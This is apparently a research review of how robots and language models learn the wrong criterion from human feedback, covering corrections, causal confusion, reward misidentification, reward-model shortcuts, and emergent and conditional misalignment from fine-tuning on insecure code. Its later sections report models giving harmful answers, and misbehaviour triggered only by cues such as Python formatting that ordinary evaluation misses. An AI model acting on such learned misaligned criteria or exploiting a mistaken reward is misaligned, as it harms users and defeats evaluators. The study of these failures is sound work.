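Mehta and Losey (2022) produced a simple case of this mistake in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Simulated people taught a real six-jointed arm to reach a goal while avoiding a laptop or keeping a cup upright, but the arm's only feature was its distance from the goal. A coactive learner, which uses the ordinary weight update, treated every correction as information about that distance. After 20 inputs, it had more regret than a neural network that could also learn a reward directly from the arm's position. When both learners had all the relevant features, the coactive learner did as well as the network on the laptop task and better on the cup task.

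### How much of the push the robot can explain

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, describes a way for a robot to detect when none of its explanations for a person's correction is good. The method uses $\beta$, which measures how reliably a person chooses well. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but this one estimates it from each push, because a person who cares about something the robot can't represent will seem to push almost at random.

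The robot first bends its path $\xi_r$ in the direction of the push $u$, as before, and measures the features of the resulting path $\xi_h$. It then searches for the smallest push $u^*$ that would have produced the same feature totals:

$$u^*=\arg\min_{\bar u}\lVert\bar u\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Phi(\xi_r+\mu A^{-1}\bar U)=\Phi(\xi_h)$$

Here $\bar U$ is the push $\bar u$ applied at the moment of contact. If the person wanted only that change in the features, they could have saved the difference in effort.

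To turn the difference into an estimate of $\beta$, the researchers assume that the person first decides on the features they want and then picks a push that achieves them. All the pushes in that set earn the same reward, so the weights cancel and only the cost of effort remains. Laplace's method then gives the probability of the actual push, up to a constant factor:

$$P(u\mid\Phi(\xi_h),\beta)\propto\beta^{k/2}\exp\left(-\beta\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)\right)$$

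The number $k$ is how many dimensions a push has, and $\lambda$ is the price of effort. The logarithm has the slope $k/(2\beta)-\lambda(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2)$, and setting it to zero gives

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Suppose the robot's only feature is closeness to the table, and people can push down or sideways, so $k=2$. Let $\lambda=1$, and assume only the downward part of a push changes the closeness. Someone pushes almost straight down with a squared effort of 4, of which the downward part accounts for 3.9. The smallest push that changes the closeness by the same amount has a squared effort of 3.9, so $\hat\beta=2/(2\times0.1)=10$. Someone else pushes just as hard but mostly sideways, and the downward part accounts for only 1. Then $\hat\beta=2/(2\times3)\approx0.33$, because the robot's feature doesn't account for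 most of the effort.

Whether 0.33 is low depends on the robot and on the value of $\lambda$. The researchers therefore recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and measured how often each value of $\hat\beta$ occurred when the robot had the relevant feature ($E=1$) and when it didn't ($E=0$). They did this separately for each feature, because people often change several by accident. Bayes' rule then converts a new $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the robot can explain the push, and this probability scales the ordinary update:

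$$\theta\leftarrow\hat\theta+\alpha\,\frac{\Gamma_1}{\Gamma_1+\Gamma_0}\,\Delta\Phi$$

$$\Gamma_1=P(E=1\mid\hat\beta)\,e^{\theta\cdot\Delta\Phi},\qquad\Gamma_0=P(E=0\mid\hat\beta)\left(\frac{\nu}{\pi}\right)^{k/2}e^{-\nu\lVert\Delta\Phi\rVert^2}$$

In $\Gamma_0$, the robot treats the change in its features as random noise, and $\nu$ sets how narrow that noise is. If the robot is certain that it can explain the push, $\Gamma_0$ is zero and the update reduces to the ordinary one. If it is certain that it can't, the weights do not change. Because $\theta$ appears on both sides of the equation, the robot has to solve it numerically.

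To continue the example, suppose a $\hat\beta$ of 10 is 19 times as common among pushes the robot can explain as among those it can't, and a $\hat\beta$ of 0.33 is nine times as common among those it can't explain as among those it can. Starting from even odds, the robot gives the first push a 95% chance of being one it can explain and the second a 10% chance. If the remaining terms in $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_0$ are equal and $\alpha=0.5$, the updates are as follows.

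| Push | $\hat\beta$ | Change in closeness | Ordinary update | Scaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight down | 10 | 0.6 | +0.30 | +0.285 |
| Mostly sideways | 0.33 | 0.3 | +0.15 | +0.015 |

### Does the test help real users?

Twelve people pushed a seven-jointed robot arm to correct its distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of its cup. The arm recorded the pushes but did not learn from them. Afterwards, the researchers varied which features the robot had and computed $\hat\beta$ for each version. $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person meant to correct (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017).

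Twelve other people then taught the arm while it was learning. In some tasks it carried a cup too high, and in others it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Everyone used both the ordinary update and the scaled one without knowing how either worked. When the feature was missing, the researchers told participants to correct any other unwanted changes they noticed.

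| Scaled update compared with ordinary update | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, measured in feature totals | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) | lower (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights | no significant difference (p = 0.1584) | less (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the scaled update (p = 0.0046). They did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot without a feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright, and the test only keeps it from making something else worse.

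The study suggests that this protection does little harm when the robot does have the right feature. But the researchers had calibrated the test on the same kinds of corrections, and they acknowledge that without calibration, the choice of $\lambda$ and $\nu$ can greatly affect the results. Calibration requires examples of pushes that the robot's features can't account for, so a designer has to anticipate some of the ways the feature list might be incomplete.

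### Teaching the missing feature

A robot with low confidence can stop and ask for clarification instead of ignoring the push, or it can use a separate fallback learner, as *CRAFT* does for household rules it can't express. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks the person to teach it the feature it lacks.

When $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot requests several feature traces. A feature trace is a movement from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person puts the robot's hand above the laptop and leads it away until the distance seems safe, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. A neural network $\phi_\psi$ learns to give earlier states on a trace higher values than later ones, using the probability

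$$P(s\text{ ranks above }s')=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\phi_\psi(s')-\phi_\psi(s)\right)}$$

where $s$ comes before $s'$. Every pair of states counts as an example, so a trace with 30 states supplies 435 comparisons. The network also learns that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one.

The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero and returns to the push it couldn't explain. That push moved the arm away from the laptop, so $\Delta\Phi$ for the new feature is negative, and the ordinary update gives the feature a negative weight. The robot has now learned from the traces how to measure closeness to a laptop, and from the original correction that closeness is bad. Since the feature has a value everywhere, the correction can now affect paths that the person never touched.

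Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a seven-jointed arm with two known features and one missing one. They compared it with a neural network that had the same known features and more data, and that learned the reward from whole demonstrations. They measured how far each learned reward was from the true one at 10,000 states across the arm's workspace, many of them far from the training examples. Feature traces led to a smaller error however much data the learners had (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). In their longer account of the work, four traces were enough to teach closeness to the table or to a laptop, but a feature that also penalised passing between two objects needed more.

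Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. Combined with an expert's corrections, these features still produced better rewards than the network trained on demonstrations. That advantage disappeared when the robot started with no features and had to build the whole reward from the ones these users taught. The participants also used a mouse instead of a real arm, which several found frustrating.

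Mehta and Losey found the opposite. When one feature was missing, their neural network had less regret than Feature Expansive Reward Learning on all three of their tasks, even though that method also received separate demonstrations of the missing feature. The results may differ partly because the measures did. Mehta and Losey measured regret on the task the simulated person was teaching, where something close to a local repair can do well. Bobu and colleagues measured error across the workspace, which is a stricter test of whether the robot has learned a general criterion.

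What a network can learn from feature traces also depends on its input. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to train on positions and orientations together because the two were correlated in the data, so they used only one or the other for each feature. This helped the network, but it meant that someone had already decided whether the feature concerned position or orientation. Ngui and colleagues tried to teach a robot to avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup. The network from Feature Expansive Reward Learning had no input that distinguished open cups from closed ones, so it learned the same feature for both. Two models that received this information, and whose training included traces marked as showing no preference, had close to zero error for the closed cup.

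People may not know how to provide the traces either. Participants in the simulator study knew which feature to teach because the researchers had told them. Someone who pushes a robot away at home may have only a vague sense that it is too close, and Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a feature people might not know how to demonstrate.

### Missing, or tied to the wrong place

Sometimes a robot can't explain a correction even though it has learned about the relevant feature before. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) considers features that fail when the layout of a room changes. A network trained with a laptop in one position may have learned to avoid that part of the table rather than the laptop. If the laptop moves, the feature's value stays high over the empty spot and is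 zero above the laptop. A push away from the laptop then changes nothing the robot can measure, so the robot has low confidence that it can explain the push.

If the robot assumes that a feature is missing, it will ask for new traces and add a second laptop feature, then perhaps a third after the next move. Each addition requires effort from the person and gives the robot another feature that might match a later correction by chance.

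Moving the existing feature would be better, but the robot has to identify which object the feature belongs to. Suppose a vase stood on the laptop during training, and the laptop has since moved while the vase stayed in place. The training data fit a feature about laptops and a feature about vases equally well, so the robot can't determine from them whether the feature should move.

Lourenço and colleagues use the new correction to decide. Let $\Delta$ be the displacement from the laptop's new position back to its old one. The robot shifts both its planned path and the corrected path by $\Delta$, which puts them where the laptop used to be, and looks for the smallest push that would have produced the same feature change there:

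$$u^*_\Delta=\arg\min_{\bar u}\lVert\bar u\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Phi(\xi_r+\Delta+\mu A^{-1}\bar U)=\Phi(\xi_h+\Delta)$$

It then computes a confidence $\hat\beta_\Delta$ with the same formula, using $u^*_\Delta$ in place of $u^*$. If $\hat\beta_\Delta$ is high for some feature, the push would have made sense with the laptop in its old place, so the robot ties that feature to the laptop and moves it. If $\hat\beta_\Delta$ is low for every feature, the robot concludes that one is missing and asks for traces.

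In the vase example, if the person pushes the arm away from the laptop in its new place, the robot would move the feature from the vase to the laptop. If the person lets the arm pass over the laptop, the feature stays with the vase. But a push near the laptop doesn't show that the vase never mattered, since the household may want cups kept away from both. The robot would need further corrections near the vase to find out.

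The researchers demonstrated the method with a simulated seven-jointed arm, a laptop and a vase. The robot had learned one feature for each object but not which feature belonged to which object. The researchers moved the laptop, then pushed the arm away from the laptop's new position. Both features were zero before and after the push, so neither could explain the push. When the robot shifted the paths back, the laptop feature fell from 20.13 to 18.6 and the vase feature stayed at zero. For the vase feature, the smallest equivalent push was no push at all, so confidence was low. For the laptop feature, it equalled the actual push, so confidence was high, and the robot moved that feature to the laptop's new position.

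This shows that the calculation can work, but not how often. Lourenço and colleagues report only one scenario, in which the vase was some distance from the laptop during training, so the harder case with the vase on top is untested. The method also assumes that people correct one feature at a time, and someone has to tune the threshold between high and low confidence.

### Wrong explanations that fit

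Both repairs begin when the robot has low confidence in its explanations, but a robot can also be confident in the wrong one. In an earlier part of their work, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm from a shelf to a table while keeping its coffee cup away from their bodies. The robot had features for efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop, but none for distance from a person. From one starting position, the demonstrations rightly gave the robot low confidence in every explanation. From another, some people's paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they were trying to avoid the laptop.

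Giving the robot more features in advance makes such matches more likely. In the earlier example, the sideways push had a $\hat\beta$ of 0.33 for closeness to the table. Suppose the robot also has a feature for distance from a vase to the side. The sideways part of the push has a squared effort of 3, so $\hat\beta$ for the vase is $2/(2\times1)=1$. With enough features, one will match the direction of almost any push, and $\hat\beta$ for that feature has no upper limit. The researchers call this a fundamental problem for expressive hypothesis spaces, where some criterion may always fit a single correction. The robot could explain each correction separately, so it would need many varied corrections to find that no single criterion explained them all.

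Low confidence is ambiguous too, because it can result from a missing feature or a clumsy push. The person who pushed mostly sideways may have cared about something the robot can't represent, or may have wanted the cup lower and pushed at a poor angle. $\hat\beta$ is the same in both cases. If the robot always assumes a feature is missing, it will sometimes ask a clumsy person to teach it a feature it already has.

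This can happen even when people aren't clumsy. When the researchers asked the same 12 people to keep the cup close to the table, most of them lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the distance from the table at every point on the path, so the path that scored best dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Individual demonstrations therefore looked like poor attempts, even though the robot had a feature for what people were trying to show. It identified the right feature only when it combined all 12 demonstrations.

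Merker and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they gave each feature its own reliability $\beta_i$:

$$P(\xi\mid\theta,\beta)\propto\exp\left(\sum_i\beta_i\theta_i\Phi_i(\xi)\right)$$

Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects what people do. When this product is close to zero, the person may not care about the feature or may not have paid attention to it, and their behaviour can't show which. Asking the person could reveal the reason, but Merker and colleagues' robot can ask only about features already on its list. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which directs people's attention to uncertain features when they compare options, also starts from a list of candidates.

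Even when a feature list isn't missing anything, it may contain irrelevant features or describe the right thing at the wrong level of abstraction, as *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* notes. Suppose someone pushes a cup away from a laptop because they want liquids kept away from all electronics. A robot with a feature for distance from the laptop can explain that push almost perfectly, so the confidence test gives no warning, and the robot will still carry the next cup over a phone.

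## How a learner mistakes the cause and adopts the wrong criterion

Someone wants a robot arm to pick up boxes that are big enough to store toys. The robot shows them pairs of attempts, each with one attempt that lifts a large red box and one that lifts a small blue box, and the person always prefers the large red box. The robot can measure both size and colour, so it has the feature it needs, but it may still infer that the person likes red. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a method that asks people for reasons along with their preferences. The robot's mistake is a causal misattribution, because it treats colour, the distractor feature, as what made the attempts good when colour only accompanied them.

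| Choice | "Larger is better" picks | "Redder is better" picks |
|---|---|---|
| Large red or small blue (every training case) | large red | large red |
| Large red or small red | large red | either |
| Large blue or small red | large blue | small red |

If the person sometimes picks the wrong box by accident, this noise tends to cancel out as feedback accumulates. If a feature is missing, the robot's model often fits the feedback poorly, and a confidence test may detect that. But when a distractor fits all the feedback, the robot predicts every preference correctly, so the test has no poor fit to detect. A thousand more pairs of the same kind only increase the robot's confidence in the wrong criterion.

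The ordinary weight update changes each feature's weight in proportion to how much that feature differs between the two options, whether or not it caused the correction. Suppose the large red box exceeds the small blue one by 1 unit of size and 2 units of redness. With both weights starting at zero and $\alpha=0.5$, one correction towards the large red box changes the weights to 0.5 for size and 1 for redness. When the robot later compares a large blue box with a small red one, the difference in features is (1, −2) and the difference in reward is $0.5-2=-1.5$, so it picks the small red box.

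If the person corrects that choice, the update adds $0.5\times(1,-2)$ and the weights become (1, 0), which is correct. So one correction can undo a misattribution when it comes from a situation that separates the two features, but nobody has a reason to give that correction until such a situation arises.

### The brake light

The best-known example of causal misattribution comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard covered. The first network learns to brake when the light is on and drives badly, while the second learns to brake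 for pedestrians.

An invented example shows why the recordings don't expose the mistake. Suppose the expert drives for 1,000 video frames and brakes five times, for 30 frames each time. The light in each frame reflects what the expert did one frame earlier, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it. The rule predicts 990 of the 1,000 actions correctly, and it will do about as well on any other recording of the same expert. On the road, however, the network controls the brake, so when the light is off, the network doesn't brake and the light stays off.

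De Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in five simulated tasks by letting the learner observe the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, a small number on the screen showed the last move. Learners predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings almost perfectly, whether or not they saw the previous action. But those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or never did. In Pong, the learner that saw the previous action played worse even though its predictions were more accurate.

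The researchers also cited an earlier experiment in which another team trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with or without a record of the car's recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Lower is better in every row. With the history, the network predicted the expert better but had roughly twice as many collisions. Results varied widely between runs, particularly for collisions, so the evidence for the reversal is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

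### Finding the cause by intervening

If the learner observes $n$ separate features, each one either influences the expert or doesn't, which gives $2^n$ possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act on any of these sets:

$$\pi_G(X)=f([X\odot G,\;G])$$

Here $X$ lists the feature values, and $G$ has a 1 for each feature in the set and a 0 for each of the others. Multiplying the two lists item by item sets the excluded features to zero. The network also receives $G$, so it can distinguish an excluded feature from one whose value happens to be zero.

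The learner then needs evidence that the recordings can't supply, and it can get this in two ways. It can find the situations in which its candidate policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do there. Or it can try out different sets, record the total reward of each run and fit a score $w_i$ to every feature, so that

$$p(G)\propto\exp(w\cdot G)$$

The probability rises for sets that contain useful features and falls for sets that contain the brake light. Both methods separate a feature from what usually appears with it, as the near-identical placement did for the glass and the laptop.

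Trying out the sets identified the right causes in two of the simpler tasks, a car on a hill and a one-legged hopping robot, after tens of runs. Asking the expert also worked there and took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the learner gets into. In the Atari games, only trying out the sets worked. The researchers' explanation is that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the game's real score. This limits the method's usefulness for a robot that learns from corrections, which usually has a person to ask but no score.

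The search also depends on having features that separate the cause from the distractor. De Haan and colleagues mixed the hill car's three inputs so that each contained some of both, which meant that no choice of inputs could keep the cause and drop the distractor. The reward after 20 questions to the expert fell from −140 to −165.

Later researchers have disagreed about the diagnosis. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. Others blame covariate shift, in which the learner's own actions lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews this dispute and concludes that the problem is unsolved under either diagnosis. Each known case has needed its own fix or the demanding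 remedy of continually asking the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. The paper also gives a case in which copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut. *GABRIL* (2025) also records where the human demonstrator looks. If a driver looks at the pedestrian and not the dashboard, the learner gets a clue that the actions alone don't contain.

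### Right about preferences, wrong in practice

A learner that infers a reward from people's preferences can make the same mistake, and then look for behaviour that exploits it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this reward misidentification in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. A misidentified reward predicts new preferences with few errors, but a robot that maximises it behaves badly.

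The researchers studied three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to generate 52,326 preferences between pairs of trajectories. A neural network learned a reward from these preferences, and a robot then trained for a million steps to maximise it. Another robot trained on the true reward for comparison.

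| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out preferences | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after training on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward for the first robot's behaviour | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward for the second robot's behaviour | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

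The last two rows show that the learned reward scored the bad behaviour higher than the good behaviour in all three tasks, so the robots did not simply fail to find good behaviour.

In Feeding, the distractor was a distorted version of the right feature. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward contains a term like $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. Nearly all training trajectories approached from the front, where $-|d|$ and $-d$ are equal. The network learned something closer to $-d$, which keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

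In Reacher, the network gave a slightly positive weight to the speed of the arm's joints, because fast movement and high reward went together slightly more often than not in the training data. The weight hardly affected predictions at ordinary speeds, but the robot could move far faster than anything in the data, and it learned to fold its arm and spin. The network had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test comparisons, but it had never been given a folded arm that was spinning.

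The 52,326 comparisons probably came from only a few hundred movements, because 324 trajectories can form exactly that many pairs. The researchers generated all of these movements by adding random actions to an expert's behaviour. More comparisons between the same movements can't show how the person would judge a spoon behind the head.

Tien and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. Removing irrelevant inputs improved Reacher greatly, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. It didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the robot needed. In Itch Scratching, adding data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs didn't produce a reward that worked. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers supplied a ready-made feature for whether the robot had made a scratching movement.

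Noise and missing features, although separate problems, made misattribution worse. When the simulated person made random errors, accuracy on held-out preferences stayed high while the robot's performance dropped sharply. When the input to the network for Feeding left out information about the food, the network put more weight on the spoon's position and on irrelevant joint movements. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A robot trained on the true reward without information about the food still succeeded 99.0% of the time, so that information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

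All the preferences came from a formula, so the study doesn't measure how often real people's feedback misleads a robot in this way. It does show that a high score on held-out feedback is poor evidence that the learner has found the right criterion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the problem to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. Agents confused getting the coin with running to the right. The reward there was correct throughout, but the agents learned the wrong goal from it.

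### Reward models that try to separate causes from companions

Developers of language models train reward models on people's preferences between replies, then train the language model to write replies that score well. Long or neatly formatted replies often win these comparisons, so a reward model can learn to score length or formatting instead of quality. Some early remedies targeted length. By 2024, researchers were also trying to handle misleading features that nobody had identified in advance, and methods from 2025 and 2026 try to separate such features explicitly from the causes of quality.

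The approach of Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, is to name the causes instead. A large language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites replies so that one of these attributes gets better or worse and everything else changes as little as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also sees pairs of replies next to an unrelated question, which neither reply answers, and learns to score them equally. Written as a quantity to maximise, the training objective is

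$$\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta)+\lambda\sum_{\text{ties}}\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the first reply's score minus the second's, with the preferred reply first if there is one, and $\sigma(\Delta)=1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. The first sum rises as preferred replies pull ahead. The second is highest when tied replies have the same score, so a reward model that favours the longer reply to an irrelevant question loses by it.

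This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, from 81.2% to 87.8% with Google's Gemma-2-9B as the base model. An earlier method that also added artificial comparisons reached 82.5%. The new method improved on it most in safety and reasoning, but did slightly worse in ordinary chat in five of the six combinations of base model and training method. The researchers also tested the reward models on versions of the benchmark with paraphrases, irrelevant text and other changes that should make no difference. Accuracy there fell by 19.8% relative to the original benchmark, only slightly less than the 21.5% drop for the earlier method.

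Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, training of this kind recovers the true causes with an error that grows only slowly with the number of distractors. The proof assumes that quality depends only on the named causes, that each rewrite changes exactly one of them, and that changing a cause never changes a distractor. They question the last assumption themselves, because making an answer clearer can also change its length. This is partly why they introduced the comparisons with unrelated questions.

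In this method, a language model identifies the causes using its prior knowledge of good answers, rather than the preferences. Replacing the original model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the weaker Gemma-3-27B still gave 85.2%, so the method doesn't depend on one particular model. But two language models can share a mistaken idea of quality. A fixed list also can't easily accommodate an attribute that is a cause in one situation and a distractor in another. For example, length shouldn't matter for a proof, but it matters a great deal when someone asks for a one-sentence summary.

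Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, do without a list. Their network divides its internal description $h$ of a reply into a "causal" part $z^c$ and a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$, and computes the reward $r$ from $z^c$ alone. Training maximises

$$I(z^c;r)-\lambda\,I(h;z^c)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The causal part should therefore predict the reward while keeping as little else as possible. A second component tries to predict people's preferences from $z^{nc}$, and the network learns to make that impossible.

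To test this, the researchers added a distractor, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of the preferred replies in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. They then tested on data where both kinds were equally likely to have it. Compared with training on clean data, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy, while theirs lost 1.7.

That is a large improvement, but the division can't identify causes in general. It separates what predicts preferences from what doesn't, and a perfect distractor predicts them as well as the cause does. If the phrase had appeared in every preferred reply and no rejected one, the objective would have favoured putting it in $z^c$, and the second component would have driven it out of $z^{nc}$. The method can help when the association is imperfect, as with the planted phrase, because the exceptions are evidence against the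 distractor. It couldn't identify size as what the person cared about from Hwang and colleagues' training pairs.

Yang and colleagues' results also support Tien and colleagues' warning about accuracy. On mathematical problems, an older method called InfoRM predicted preferences almost as well as an ordinary reward model, with 66.1% accuracy against 67.9%. But a language model trained with InfoRM solved only 48.0% of the problems, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the ordinary reward model and 74.0% for one trained with the new method.

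### Insecure code with and without a reason

Language models can also draw a much wider lesson from narrow training than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they continued its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. The dataset paired programming requests with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for security holes, and the replies didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) mention answers that suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and others that advocated wiping out humanity.

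The replies fit at least two descriptions of what the model should do: "write code with security holes" and "harm the people you are helping". The first, narrower description would have confined the change to programming.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a control experiment in which the model still learned from insecure code, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The broad change didn't appear in this control, or in another where the code was secure. So learning to produce insecure code wasn't enough to change the model's general conduct, and the context in which the training data presented the code also mattered.

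Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this observation into a training method. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then remove it when they use the model. In a simple test, they trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on replies that were all in Spanish and all in capitals. When the training instruction was to speak Spanish, the model mostly learned the capitals. Given a new instruction to be concise, it wrote 75% of its replies in capitalised English, which it had not seen in training. When the training instruction was to write in capitals, 96% of its replies were in ordinary Spanish. The training replies were the same in both cases, so the instruction determined which feature carried over.

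The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad change that training on insecure code caused in GPT-4.1, though the model still wrote insecure code. A more specific instruction, that the model's code often contains a subtle error, also worked. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention errors had no such effect, so the protection depended on the instruction's meaning.

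Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change. A simplified calculation shows how. If the model gives a trait the probability $p=\sigma(z)$, training on an example of the trait increases $\log\sigma(z)$, whose slope is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\log\sigma(z)=1-p$$

Without an instruction, $p$ might be 0.02, and the pressure to raise $z$ would be 0.98. If the instruction already makes the trait likely, with $p=0.9$, the pressure is only 0.1, so the model has little left to learn about that trait.

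Two further experiments support this explanation. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Alice speaks German, then trained it on German replies with the instruction "You are Alice." The instruction made German less likely to spread to other characters, but it had no such effect on a model that hadn't learned about Alice. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that brought out a trait more strongly before training tended to suppress it more afterwards. If the instruction brought out more of the trait than the training replies contained, training could reduce the trait below its original level.

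### When the reason becomes a trigger

A stated reason may limit where a trait appears without removing it. When Tan and colleagues told the model trained on the legitimate requests that the user was teaching a class on cybersecurity, it gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The original model gave none when given the same instruction. Even the instruction "You write secure code" could lead a model trained with inoculation to give misaligned answers.

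In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed with GPT-4.1 that the control was less clean than it had seemed. They also tested the common remedy of mixing bad training data with good. They trained models on insecure code and helpful conversations in various proportions, then asked them the eight questions from the original study. In one version of the test, they told the model to format its answer as Python text, which resembled the programming data.

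| Misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction, up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Python format, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python format, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, the model learned from recipes that contained poison if and only if they contained fish. When these recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o always responded harmlessly to an ordinary remark about being bored on a road trip. When the trip was a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

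These models learned a criterion broader than a local repair but narrower than a fully general one. Their bad conduct extended to subjects far from code or cooking, but only when the request somehow resembled the training data. The format of an answer and the mention of fishing are distractors, because neither is a reason to behave worse. An evaluator who tests only ordinary requests can't distinguish such a model from a harmless one.

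These experiments differ from a single correction in two ways. They use many examples, such as the 6,000 samples of insecure code in one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, and each example presents the flawed behaviour as the right answer, whereas a correction presents it as wrong. The results therefore don't show that correcting a model once would change its general conduct, or that adding a reason to one correction would keep the change narrow. They show that the same behaviour can teach different criteria depending on the reason that accompanies it, and that what the model already associates with the behaviour affects how far the lesson spreads. Neither effect depends in principle on having thousands of examples, but only experiments that train on very little feedback, such as a single sentence, can show how strong the effects would be after one correction.

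### Replications and rival explanations

Domingues and colleagues carried out a broad replication in November 2026, with eight open models and 13 training datasets. Instead of relying on a few general questions, they measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items. They left out items on the subject of the training data and measured each change as a share of the room for deterioration:

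$$\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r$ is the proportion of replies that show the behaviour. A rise from 10% to 28%, for example, gives 0.2.

The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained models on good answers to the same prompts, and those models hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning alone, or the wording of the test questions, caused the effect. But Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect confusion. Qwen3.8 may have barely changed because of its design, since the training method modified only some of the components that combine information across a text. The researchers did only one training run for each combination of model and dataset.

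Training on insecure code had a weaker effect here than in the original study. Averaged over the eight models, it produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, while training on incorrect financial advice produced 18%. But insecure code also raised the score for discrimination by 0.18. A researcher who used only the original questions would have missed that change and concluded that the training was harmless. The earlier effect was also strongest in GPT-4o and one version of Qwen, and this comparison included neither.

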